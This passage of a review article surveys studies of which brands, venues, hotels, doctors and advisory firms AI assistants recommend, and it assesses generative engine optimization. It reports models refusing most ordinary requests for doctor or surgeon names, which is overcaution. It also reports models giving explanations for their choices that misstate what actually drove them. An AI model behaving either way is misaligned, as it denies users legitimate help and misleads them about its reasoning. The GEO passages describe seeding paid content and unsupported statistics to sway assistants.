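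Endorsements also had large effects in other experiments. In ACES, an "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%. The models responded to these tags as reasonably skeptical shoppers would, but a claim of authority in a product description is also advertising and isn't labeled as such.

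### When every rival does it

In their last main experiment, Chu and Hou returned to lists of ten products and varied how many of the nine invented brands used the authority line. The real brand always kept its neutral description.

| Rivals using the line | Real brand's share | Share of each rival using it | Share of each rival not using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
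| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

When only one rival has the line, that rival gets four-fifths of the recommendations. As more rivals copy the line, it stops setting them apart, and the models go back to recommending the famous name. The famous name's recovery was almost complete with Claude, at 99.4%, and weakest with Gemini, at 84.9%. Rivals without the line received no recommendations in 1,414 trials in which at least one competitor had it.

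Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. Similarly, each invented brand does better with the line, however many others use it, because a brand without it gets nothing. But the invented brands' combined share falls from 80% when one of them uses the line to 6% when all nine do.

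The situation only partly resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had acted. The rivals started with nothing, so even 0.7% each is a slight improvement for them. But the first brand to use the line loses its lead, and the buyer now reads nine reports of clinical trials that never happened and gets the same moisturizer as before.

The experiment also doesn't test what happens if CeraVe, the incumbent, uses the same line. All ten offers would then be identical again, and CeraVe would presumably win every time. A newcomer's advantage from this kind of writing, which marketers call generative engine optimization (GEO), would therefore last only until its competitors copied it.

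### What models choose among real products

Identical offers are rare in a real shop. In ACES, a model sees a screenshot of eight real products from Amazon in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. Allouah and colleagues, two of whom work at MyCustomAI, ran this test 1,000 times for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions each time. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. Among staplers, the models never chose Amazon Basics or Arrow.

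Amazon Basics did poorly despite being a well-known brand. The products also differed in price, rating and reviews, and the analysis combines everything else that made a product attractive, including its brand, into a single score. The market shares therefore show that purchases can concentrate on a few products, but not that fame is the cause. The shares also shifted substantially when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

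A product's position strongly affected whether the models chose it. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 had a 4.5% chance of choosing in the bottom right corner had about five times that chance in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and it remained when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot. A marketplace, or anyone else who controls the order of a list, can therefore favor a firm regardless of its name.

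Experiments on 17 models support the idea that weak cues guide choices when strong ones are tied. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two similar products in an online shop, sometimes adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" or an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter. When the products kept their original ratings and prices, such lines raised a product's chance of being chosen by 13 percentage points for GPT-5 and 8 for OpenAI's o3. When both products had the same rating and price, the effects rose to 53 and 48 points.

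Cherep and colleagues did not vary how famous the brands were, but the pattern matches the one for brand names in Chu and Hou's experiments. They also gave the same choices to 30 people, who reacted much less. A higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 81 percentage points with OpenAI's o4-mini and by 5 points among people, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. If models follow a single cue that closely, a modest advantage in reputation could win a firm nearly all of a model's recommendations but only a few more human customers.

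### Hotel chains and independents

Two studies of hotel bookings seem to disagree about well-known chains. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between real New York hotels, with their names, prices, star ratings and review scores. Five small models picked the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time, so their choices revealed no preferences between hotels. Eleven of the other 23 preferred each of the five large chains in the study (Hilton, Marriott, IHG, Hyatt and Wyndham) to a comparable independent hotel.

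Location explained some of this. After Kireyev adjusted for neighborhood, the number fell from 11 to 7. GPT-5.4 had the strongest preference, for Wyndham. Its odds of booking a Wyndham hotel over a comparable independent were about 9 to 1, or 3.4 to 1 after the adjustment. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different developers.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, found the opposite, if anything. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers assign every feature of an option at random and work out how much each feature matters from many choices. Twelve models each chose among five invented hotels more than 3,000 times.

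| Feature | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points |
| $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 points |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 points |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points |
| Part of a major international chain | −1.8 points |

The two findings are compatible, because the studies tested different things. Baig and colleagues showed the models only the words "part of a major international hotel chain", beside a made-up name such as Hotel Marlowe. There was no famous name to recognize. Kireyev used real names, which bring in whatever a model has learned about Hilton or about that particular hotel. But real hotels also differ in ways the analysis doesn't capture. The models saw each hotel's amenities, for example, and the brand analysis doesn't adjust for them. Random assignment makes Baig and colleagues' estimate more trustworthy,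 but it answers a narrower question. (Two of them work at Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also paid for the computing.)

In the hotel experiment, the review count is closer to a measure of prominence than the chain label is. Some preference for 2,100 reviews over 45 is reasonable, and the models did give a high rating more weight when many reviews backed it. But under the assumptions used earlier for a newcomer's reviews, the extra 2,055 reviews would raise the estimated quality of a hotel rated 4.7 by less than 0.06 stars. Given how much star ratings affected these models' recommendations, that would explain about 3 of the 8.3 points. The rest looks like a preference for popularity itself, unless a large number of reviews also indicates something useful about a hotel that its rating doesn't.

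That gap is small compared with the effects of rating and price. Baig and colleagues estimated that the extra reviews were worth $33 a night and the higher rating $126. A small hotel could overcome the gap by being cheaper or better rated, much as an invented skincare brand could overcome a famous one. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, though one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favored the first hotel by around 26 percentage points.

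The models' explanations are a poor guide to what affected their choices. One model mentioned the chain or brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although chain membership hardly affected the choices. Position and the number of reviews did affect them, but the models almost never mentioned position and rarely mentioned the number of reviews. A user who asks why an assistant recommended a hotel may therefore hear about its brand when the recommendation depended on the number of reviews.

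### The list itself

All of these were closed-list tests, but a small variation by Chu and Hou shows how much the choice of candidates matters. They added a simple search step that compared each product's description with the user's request and passed only the five closest matches to the model. The real brand's description matched poorly, ranking 8.5 out of ten on average. When no rival used the authority line, the brand never reached the model, and its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero. When the search step passed on all ten products, the share returned to 100%.

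Commercial search engines use far more than text similarity, so this doesn't mean that search generally works against famous brands. But a strong preference for a brand at the moment of choice may have no effect if an earlier step removes that brand. The same applies to obscure firms, which are more likely to be missing. For example, HydraSync Therapy was a candidate in every moisturizer trial only because Chu and Hou had typed it in.

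*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that models often leave out even large, established brands when a request names only a category. A small firm with a rating 0.1 stars higher would usually have beaten CeraVe in a head-to-head test with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini, but that test named both firms, so it doesn't measure how often either model would have considered the small firm without being given its name.

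## Which businesses get into an open-ended answer?

When someone asks an assistant for a recommendation without supplying candidates, most businesses in the market have almost no chance of appearing. To find out how many, an auditor needs a list of every business in that market, because the answers show only the businesses that were recommended. A catalog of brands chosen in advance is only a partial substitute, because its compilers tend to think of brands that are already fairly well known.

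### A census of places to eat in Bali

Pitenin's list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars covers two areas of Bali, Canggu and Ubud. It comes from Google's map data, which returns at most 20 places per search and so would have left out venues on the busiest streets. Whenever a search reached that limit, Pitenin split the area into four smaller ones and searched each of them, down to a radius of 130 meters. Pitenin also looked up names that the assistants had recommended but the list lacked, which added another 70 venues.

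The Google list still leaves out many food stalls and hotel outlets. Pitenin uses its overlap with a separate directory, Foursquare, to estimate that a list of every kind of food outlet might have about 9,400 entries. By that estimate, the assistants would have missed about 93% of the market, compared with 85.6% on the Google list.

The 96 requests were phrased as a visitor might phrase them. They covered eight kinds of visitor, including remote workers, couples, families and vegans, with six wordings for each kind in each area. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search on, answered each request between 3 and 10 times over seven days. Even among venues with 50 or more Google ratings, which are unlikely to be tiny or new, the assistants never recommended 72.6%.

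No small group seems to dominate among the venues that did appear. The most recommended, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, received only 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 venues together received 28.5%. Pitenin concludes that it is hard for a venue to be recommended at all, but that competition is fairly open among those that are.

A top share of 1.9% is still compatible with a few venues dominating each kind of request, because each combination of visitor type and area accounts for only 138 of the 2,208 answers. A café that appeared in every answer to coffee enthusiasts in Ubud would have just 1.4% of the 9,791 recommendations.

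In the census, the assistants also recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, an error that other audits would mostly count as success. They seem to have invented only one name. The reviews and blog posts that get a café recommended stay online after it closes, so assistants can keep recommending it.

### Getting in and coming first

Pitenin compared the recommended venues with a sample of those that weren't recommended to see how they differed, controlling for the other factors when testing each one. A separate analysis covered which venue came first in the 1,855 answers that named at least two.

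| Factor | Odds ratio for appearing in an answer | Odds ratio for coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Prices listed | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92* |
| Number of review sites and blogs covering it | 0.90* | 1.23 |
| Star rating | 0.89* | 1.17 |

*The data can't distinguish this ratio from 1.

Among venues with similar numbers of reviews and similar information online, those with better star ratings were no more likely to appear in an answer. Among venues that did appear, the better-rated ones were more likely to come first. The differences in venues' chances of appearing are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The average venue in the analysis appeared in 0.65% of the answers it could have appeared in, and an odds ratio of 1.92 would raise that to about 1.25%.

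Pitenin attributes the pattern to search, because an assistant can recommend a venue only if one of the pages it retrieves mentions it. The model then compares the venues it has found, and can take ratings into account at that stage. This would reconcile the census with the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, where ratings mattered a great deal but the prompt already contained every hotel. A café with a rating of 4.9 and hardly any reviews might rank first in that kind of test and still never appear in a real answer.

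Being well known seems to help a venue both get into the answer and come first, since the number of reviews had a higher odds ratio than the rating for both outcomes. Pitenin's summary, that documentation gets a venue in and rating decides its rank, is therefore a little too simple.

Nor do all the entry factors measure prominence. Reviews and web mentions do, but a website and a price list mainly tell the assistant what a venue offers. An assistant can't sensibly send a backpacker on a tight budget to a place whose prices it doesn't know. Some of what looks like prominence bias at entry may therefore be missing information about fit, which an owner can supply fairly cheaply. (Well-run venues are also more likely to have websites, so building one may not help as much as the table suggests.)

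The study's funder, Norly, sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, so it stands to benefit from a finding that the number of reviews matters. But Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, and some of the results are inconvenient for the industry. For example, a Foursquare listing, which marketers often recommend for AI visibility, made no detectable difference.

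That last result depended on fixing errors in the software that matched names in the answers to venues on the list. An early version gave an odds ratio of 1.70 for a Foursquare listing. After Pitenin fixed the errors, it was 0.84, which the data can't distinguish from 1. Listed opening hours still seem to lower a venue's chances, but only because the 70 venues added later were nearly all recommended ones and had no opening-hours field. Audits with less checking may well contain similar mistakes.

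### Restaurants in 304 American neighborhoods

If the main obstacle for a business is being considered at all, giving the model a list of real venues should remove that obstacle. Chen, Weng and Moro tested this in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), which covered Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They asked five models for ten restaurants within 5 kilometers of each neighborhood's center, on behalf of 320 invented people who differed in age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby. Then they repeated every request with a list of 100 real venues to choose from. They made nearly a million requests in total.

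In the open version, where the models answered from memory, the average model never named 94.2% of the venues around a neighborhood, partly because lists of ten can't cover an area with thousands of restaurants. The number of venues nearby was by far the strongest predictor of the share left out. That share was slightly higher in areas with fewer restaurant visits and fewer Yelp reviews, while household income made no detectable difference.

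Newer models did somewhat better than older ones from the same developer:

| Model | Venues never named | Names that matched no local venue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.4% | 23.5% |

Chen and colleagues treat the unmatched names as inventions, which probably overstates how often models make names up. In Bali, 38% of the mentions that at first matched no venue on the list turned out to be nicknames, former names or variant spellings of listed venues.

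Web search did not help consistently. When GPT-6 Luna could search, the share of unmatched names fell significantly in only two of the five cities, and the share of venues it never named was higher in three. The neighborhoods with the worst coverage were largely the same with and without search. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit of doctors, by contrast, search helped a great deal. Search may help a model confirm that a venue exists without widening the range it recommends, for instance if many different requests turn up the same few articles about the best restaurants in town.

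With the list of 100, unmatched names almost disappeared, but the average model still never chose 41.5% of the venues. Random selection would have picked each venue about 32 times and left out almost none. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are selective even when they have the information.

However, the list gave only names and addresses, so the model still had to rely on its training to judge whether a restaurant was good. In Chu and Hou's skincare tests, by contrast, the prompt included ratings, and a slightly higher rating was often enough for an unknown brand to win. The 41.5% is therefore the result for a model with a complete list but very little information about most of the names on it. A directory with ratings, prices and menus might give a different result.

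The models' memory of a place seems to have reflected mostly how much people had written about it. In an analysis of which listed venues received at least one recommendation, the coefficient was 0.330 for the number of Yelp reviews and 0.023 for the Yelp rating. The average chance of being recommended was 58.5%. From there, one standard deviation more reviews corresponds to a chance of about 66%, and a rating one standard deviation higher to about 59%. Restaurants with more visitors and higher prices also did better. All the factors together explained little of the variation, so much of what decided the models' choices remains unknown. The order of the list could have played a part, since the paper doesn't mention shuffling the names between requests.

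The preference also depended on who was asking. Venues recommended to the richest profiles had 37% fewer visits than those recommended to the poorest, and their customers spent more than twice as much per transaction. Some of that is reasonable tailoring, but when Chen and colleagues gave every profile the same fairly generous budget, the richest were still recommended places that cost $13 more per transaction. In a simulation based on these recommendations, visits moved from chains to independent restaurants, so the preference for much-reviewed places did not amount to a preference for big chains.

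### Where little-known brands drop out

Pitenin had to infer what happened in the retrieval step from the final answers. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) recorded what the models' searches returned, so they could tell whether a brand was missing from the search results or was found but not recommended. They put 215 commercial requests in 19 sectors to GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low and high reasoning effort, for about 37,000 runs in total. They checked the results against a catalog of 533 brands in five tiers of prominence.

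In the table, a brand "surfaces" if it appears in the model's searches. The two middle columns of percentages are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, and the last column covers all runs.

| Tier | Examples | Surfaces in a relevant request | Recommended once it surfaces | Never surfaced in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 77% | 40% | 0% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Trello | 60% | 47% | 0% |
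| Mid-market brands | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 35% | 12% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 25% | 48% |
| Regional brands | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 13% | 52% |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives a rough chance of being recommended: 31% for a leader, 28% for a challenger, 8% for a mid-market brand, 2% for a specialist and 0.4% for a regional brand. Most of the gap between leaders and regional brands arises before the model compares them. Leaders surface about 26 times as often, but once both have surfaced, leaders are only about three times as likely to be recommended. With GPT-5.4-mini, specialists that surfaced were recommended slightly more often than leaders that surfaced.

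Challengers had a higher conversion rate than leaders in all four configurations, at 37% to 52% compared with 25% to 41%. This resembles Parikh's finding that models asked for a recommendation often choose another famous brand over the market leader. But the difference may also come from how brands appear in search results. Salesforce appears in searches about almost any sales software, including in articles about alternatives to Salesforce, while a challenger may appear mainly when it suits the request. Leaders would then have a lower conversion rate even if the models were not biased against them.

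The choice of search engine matters most for obscure brands. In some runs, Jack and colleagues replaced the developers' own search tools with Exa or Brave. Of the leaders that surfaced at all, 14% did so only with one of these outside tools, compared with 60% of the specialists. Many small brands can therefore be found on the web, but the search tool that an assistant normally uses doesn't return them.

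Brands in the lowest tiers appeared about as rarely as before when the buyer asked follow-up questions. In 750 simulated four-turn conversations with GPT-5.4-mini, the buyer mostly asked for more detail about brands from the first answer. GPT-5.5 named more than twice as many brands per answer as GPT-5.4-mini, but brands in the bottom two tiers were still absent from the vast majority of runs.

These figures have weaknesses that the Bali census does not. The catalog is a selection of brands, not a full market, so the 48% and 52% are not exact measures for small firms in general. Jack and colleagues took the top two tiers from rankings by G2 and Gartner, and the models consult such rankings when they search, so brands that are prominent by that definition are bound to surface more. They also counted a request as relevant to a brand if the sector matched, even if the country did not. A British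 payroll firm should not appear in an answer to an American buyer, and regional brands did surface much more often when the request mentioned their region. All four authors work at Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how brands market themselves to AI assistants, and the paper ends its account of each tier with advice on where to invest.

Other data on small firms shows a similar pattern. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), using records from the brand-tracking service Ranqo, found that small brands appeared in about 7% to 10% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity when the request did not name them. *The Discovery Gap* (2026) tested 112 startups from Product Hunt, a site where new products launch. ChatGPT recognized them 99.4% of the time when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of the open requests where it might have suggested them.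 Perplexity mentioned them in 8.3%. Recognition is an easier test because the question supplies the name, but the gap still suggests that a model can recognize a product and yet rarely suggest it.

### The role of third-party coverage

Assistants that search the web tend to rely more on what others have written about a business than on what it says about itself. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) looked at the web pages cited or returned for ranking questions, such as a request for the ten best smartphones. They sorted the pages into brands' own sites, social media, and "earned" media, meaning independent reviews and journalism. For cars in the United States, 82% of the sources cited by a search-enabled version of GPT-4o were earned media, compared with 45% of Google's top results. For software, the shares were 73% and 45%. For consumer electronics, 92% of the model's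 sources were earned media, and it hardly ever cited social media.

Earned media made up 93.5% of ChatGPT's sources for questions about well-known brands and 95.1% for questions about niche ones. This similar reliance on earned media still favors famous brands, because journalists and reviewers have already covered them at length. A niche firm with an excellent website but no press coverage has little of the kind of material that ChatGPT mostly cites.

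One exception is the Bali census, where the domain that the assistants cited most often belonged to a single venue, Finns Beach Club, with 5.3% of all citations compared with TripAdvisor's 2.3%. Questions that ask for a ranking naturally lead to review sites, so Chen and Chen may have found a stronger preference than other requests would show. Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that these are observations of what assistants cite. They don't show that a firm that wins press coverage will then be recommended. Jack and colleagues advise specialists to get onto authoritative lists, but they didn't test the advice by getting some brands listed and comparing them with others.

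### Can a firm write its way in?

A small industry now sells generative engine optimization (GEO) to firms. Its best-known figure comes from the paper *GEO* (2023), which introduced the term and reported that methods such as adding quotations, citations and statistics to a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%.

According to Martinez, who reviewed 45 studies of the subject, that figure comes from an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer from them. They then rewrote one of the five pages and had the model answer again. "Visibility" was the share of the answer's words that drew on that page, with more weight on words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, an increase of about 41%.

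The model was given the page in both cases, so the experiment could not show whether a search would have found it. The experiment also measured how much of an answer came from a page, not whether the answer recommended a business. The shares of the five pages always add up to 100%, so one page can gain share only if others lose it. Adding citations to other sources raised the share of the page ranked fifth by 115% on average and lowered the share of the page ranked first by 30%. This could favor lesser-known firms, but only those whose pages already reach the top five.

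Martinez splits a page's chance of a citation into three parts:

P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose an assistant always searches, retrieves a firm's page 10% of the time and cites it in 20% of those cases. The overall chance of a citation is 2%. A rewrite that raises the citation rate by 40%, from 20% to 28%, brings the overall chance to 2.8%. But if the new wording also lowers the chance of retrieval from 10% to 7%, the overall chance falls to just under 2%. Something like this happened in SAGEO Arena, a test that included the search step. Rewriting the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to be among the top 20 results, and final citations fell by 6%.

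The gains also proved hard to repeat. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most rewriting methods largely ineffective, with significant improvements in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area, by Martinez's count. Moving a page higher in the material the model reads, the aim of ordinary search optimization, worked much better. The benefits shrank as more competitors used the same methods, much as for the invented skincare brands in Chu and Hou's experiment.

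More recent tests show that wording can still have a large effect once a model is reading the page. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands. For each brand, they published an original product page and five rewrites, each by a different GEO method, on a real website. The six versions had identical specifications and nearly identical prices. ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok each received the six web addresses and ranked the products. The version rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text according to how models rank it, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

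That success has limits. Kong and colleagues had tuned CORE's texts partly on ChatGPT's rankings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the same texts directly, ranked CORE's version last on average. In all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics, an automatic check flagged numbers as contradicting the product's specifications or having no basis in them. The assistants were also given the pages' addresses, so the test doesn't show whether they would have found the pages themselves.

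According to Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, commercial generative engine optimization (GEO) firms such as Profound and AirOps try to get their clients found by generating many texts that match questions people might ask and placing them on outside sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit. Some of the third-party material that assistants rely on is therefore advertising, and readers of the final answer can't tell that a client paid for it. This favors firms that can afford the advertising over those whose only advantage is that they suit the request.

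It is still unclear whether any of this gets an obscure firm into open-ended answers. Martinez found no technique with a stable effect on discovery across platforms and over time. *The Discovery Gap* found no correlation between how well a startup had followed GEO advice and whether assistants suggested it. But ChatGPT suggested only 6 of the 112 startups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

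## Are the recommended providers better, or only better known?

An assistant that leaves out most of a market may still give good advice if the few providers it recommends are the best ones. Checking this requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on fame, which early audits of real doctors lacked. Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard for four good eye doctors in each of the 20 most populous US cities. The picks were often wrong, and 50% to 58% of them were academic physicians, compared with 17% nationally. This may be because academic physicians are better doctors or just because there are more web pages about them.

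Audits of surgeon recommendations mostly checked whether the surgeons existed. *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons* (2024) examined recommendations for surgeons who operate around the eyes and, according to Ibrahim and Zaki, found many nonexistent providers and a gender skew. Ibrahim and Zaki also describe an audit by Haupt and colleagues (2026), who sent ChatGPT 40,500 requests for an orthopedic surgeon in four cities. ChatGPT refused just over half of the requests. Fewer than half of the recommendations that Haupt and colleagues coded were valid surgeons, and those skewed male and white. Orthopedic surgery is a mostly male profession, so the skew means little unless it is compared with the profession's own demographics.

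Ibrahim and Zaki's own audit goes further, because it compares recommendations with official records of quality and misconduct.

### Matching names to official records

The audit covered primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. It tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), answering from memory, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a proprietary model, answering both from memory and with search. GPT-5.6 Terra received the same prompts both ways, so any difference between its answers comes from search. gpt-oss-120b received a larger set of 10,854 prompts.

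Ibrahim and Zaki counted a recommendation as real if its name, city and state matched an entry in the official registry. They used the records of Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, for doctors, hospitals and nursing homes, and the list kept by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, for advisory firms. They dropped names that matched more than one entry, which removed large firms such as Morgan Stanley. They allowed looser matches for hospitals, so "UCLA Medical Center" could match "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center".

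The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Terra. The quality figures cover only the recommendations that matched a real provider.

| | Real, from memory | Real, with search | Quality measure | Whole market | Picks from memory | Picks with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% | Medicare quality score | 84.1 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% | Medicare stars | 2.88 | 3.40 | 4.44 |
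| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% | Medicare stars | 3.37 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% | Share with misconduct disclosures | 5.1% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

The open-weight model did worse where the web has little information about individual providers. Only 4% of the doctors and 5 of the 9,081 nursing homes it recommended matched. Many of the unmatched homes had generic names consisting of the city and "Nursing & Rehabilitation Center".

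These match rates are somewhat too low, because a doctor with an office in a suburb counts as unmatched. Ibrahim and Zaki also counted providers anywhere in the metropolitan area, but the match rates for doctors rose only to 12.9% for recommendations made from memory and 67.8% for those made with search.

A match can also be an accident, since an invented "Dr. John Smith" will probably share a name with someone. Ibrahim and Zaki could test for this because every doctor prompt asked for primary care. Only 13.5% of clinicians in the national file work in primary care, so about that share of accidental matches should be primary care clinicians, and a far larger share of real referrals. The share was 11.4% for the open-weight model, 79.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra without search and 97.9% with search. The open-weight model's few matches were therefore coincidences, while GPT-5.6 Terra can name some real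 primary care doctors without search.

In the audit, 46% of the doctors that GPT-5.6 Terra named from memory without a match shared a name with a clinician in another city. Ibrahim and Zaki treat these as real doctors in the wrong place, but many of the shared names may be coincidences. When they shuffled the first and last names in the open-weight model's recommendations, 69% of the resulting names also belonged to someone in the national file.

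The wording of the prompt affected whether users got any names. The open-weight model refused 64% to 84% of prompts that asked which doctor or nursing home it would trust or pick for a family member, but it never refused a request to list a few well-regarded options. GPT-5.6 Terra gave names for 67% of the doctor prompts from memory and for 93% with search.

### Smaller cities

GPT-5.6 Terra's memory was better for large cities. In the largest third of metropolitan areas, 53.4% of the advisory firms it named from memory were real, compared with 36.6% in the smallest third. The shares were also higher in the largest third for doctors (16.3% compared with 9.5%) and hospitals (52.5% compared with 42.6%), but these two gaps were no longer clearly different from zero in a stricter test that treated each metropolitan area as a single observation. With search, that test showed no clear gap in any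 of the four domains.

Ibrahim and Zaki also report that the match rate for the open-weight model's doctors falls from 7.7% in the largest areas to 3.1% in the smallest, which they attribute to richer memory of big cities. Their own test suggests a simpler explanation: the matches may be coincidences, which would be more common in big cities because there are more doctors for an invented name to match. The open-weight model's hospitals are better evidence for the memory explanation, with match rates of 44.3% in the largest areas and 25.0% in the smallest.

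So search helps people in smaller cities get the name of a real provider, at least for these services. In the restaurant audit by Chen and colleagues, though, search did not even out coverage within cities.

### Nursing homes and the official stars

Nursing homes are the clearest case of an assistant picking better providers. The homes GPT-5.6 Terra named from memory were half a star above the local average, and those it named using search were 1.56 stars above it.

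Search clearly improved the picks only for nursing homes and advisory firms, and official sources are a likely reason. With search on, 88% of the nursing home answers cited at least one government page, mostly Medicare's comparison site, Care Compare. Government pages made up 35.8% of all citations for nursing homes and 20.7% for advisory firms, compared with 10.4% for hospitals and 0.3% for doctors. This explanation is an interpretation, since four domains are very few for a correlation and an assistant's citations don't show what determined its choice. Blocking the government pages and repeating the prompts would test it.

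If the interpretation is right, the 4.44 stars show that the assistant followed the official record, and the homes are better only to the extent that the record is accurate. Care Compare publishes the same ratings that the audit uses to measure quality, so an assistant that looks them up and picks five-star homes will score well whether or not the ratings reflect actual quality.

The star ratings have known faults. Medicare bases them on inspections, payroll data about staffing, and measures of care that the homes largely report themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) compared those reports with hospital admissions for 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017, and found that the homes had reported only 60% of the falls that put long-stay residents in the hospital with a major injury. The problem has continued,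 according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). Inspections also have weaknesses. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* (2023) describes complaints that homes can predict the visits, which come every 9 to 15 months, and fix problems before the inspectors arrive.

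Underreporting alone probably can't explain the 1.56-star advantage that GPT-5.6 Terra's picks had with search, though. In Sanghavi and Chen's data, the homes that reported the fewest falls had better ratings for quality of care than the homes that reported the most (3.69 stars versus 3.52). But their overall ratings, which the audit uses, were slightly lower (3.08 versus 3.22). For pressure ulcers, the homes that reported the fewest had overall ratings 0.13 stars higher. Differences of this size are about a tenth of the advantage that Terra's picks had.

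### Hospitals and doctors

The recommended hospitals were about average. With search, they were 0.13 stars above the other hospitals in their areas, a difference that could be due to chance. The open-weight model's hospitals averaged 3.49 stars, a statistically detectable but tiny advantage. Hospitals are large and widely written about, so a model can easily name real ones without knowing which are good.

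Search may not help much here because most of what it finds about hospitals is commercial or based on patients' opinions. Ramasubramanian, Joshi and Krishnan (2022), in *Wisdom of the Experts Versus Opinions of the Crowd*, compared Google ratings with Medicare stars for 2,619 hospitals and found a correlation of only 0.23. Google ratings rose with patients' reported experience but had no detectable link to scores for safety or readmissions. At that correlation, a hospital one standard deviation above average on Google would be expected to have only about a quarter of a Medicare star more than average, so an assistant that picked the hospitals patients like best would recommend nearly average ones by Medicare's measure.

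The audit can hardly show whether the recommended doctors are better. Medicare's quality score covers only some clinicians, so a difference between the recommended doctors and the rest may reflect who has a score. The score may also be a poor measure of quality. In *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2021) studied 38,830 clinicians and found no association between their scores and their hospitals' overall rate of complications after surgery, although among heart surgeons, low scores went with more deaths after bypass operations. GPT-5.6 Terra's picks with search scored slightly higher, 86.9 against 84.1, but this is weak evidence that it finds better doctors.

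With search on, the answers about doctors relied mostly on health systems' marketing and appointment-booking pages. In *Why ChatGPT favors hospitals over independent practices*, an article in the trade magazine Medical Economics, Woo (2026) similarly reports that AI answers about doctors mostly cite hospital staff lists and profile pages. Hospitals maintain such pages for every doctor they employ, while doctors with independent practices have to create their own. On this account, search favors doctors who have a big employer, even if they are neither famous nor especially good.

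### When the well-known firms have worse records

Advisory firms are the only domain where the picks from memory were worse than the market. SEC-registered firms must disclose criminal, regulatory and civil cases against them, and 5.1% of the firms in the registry have at least one disclosure. The share was 39.4% among the open-weight model's picks and 18.3% among GPT-5.6 Terra's picks from memory.

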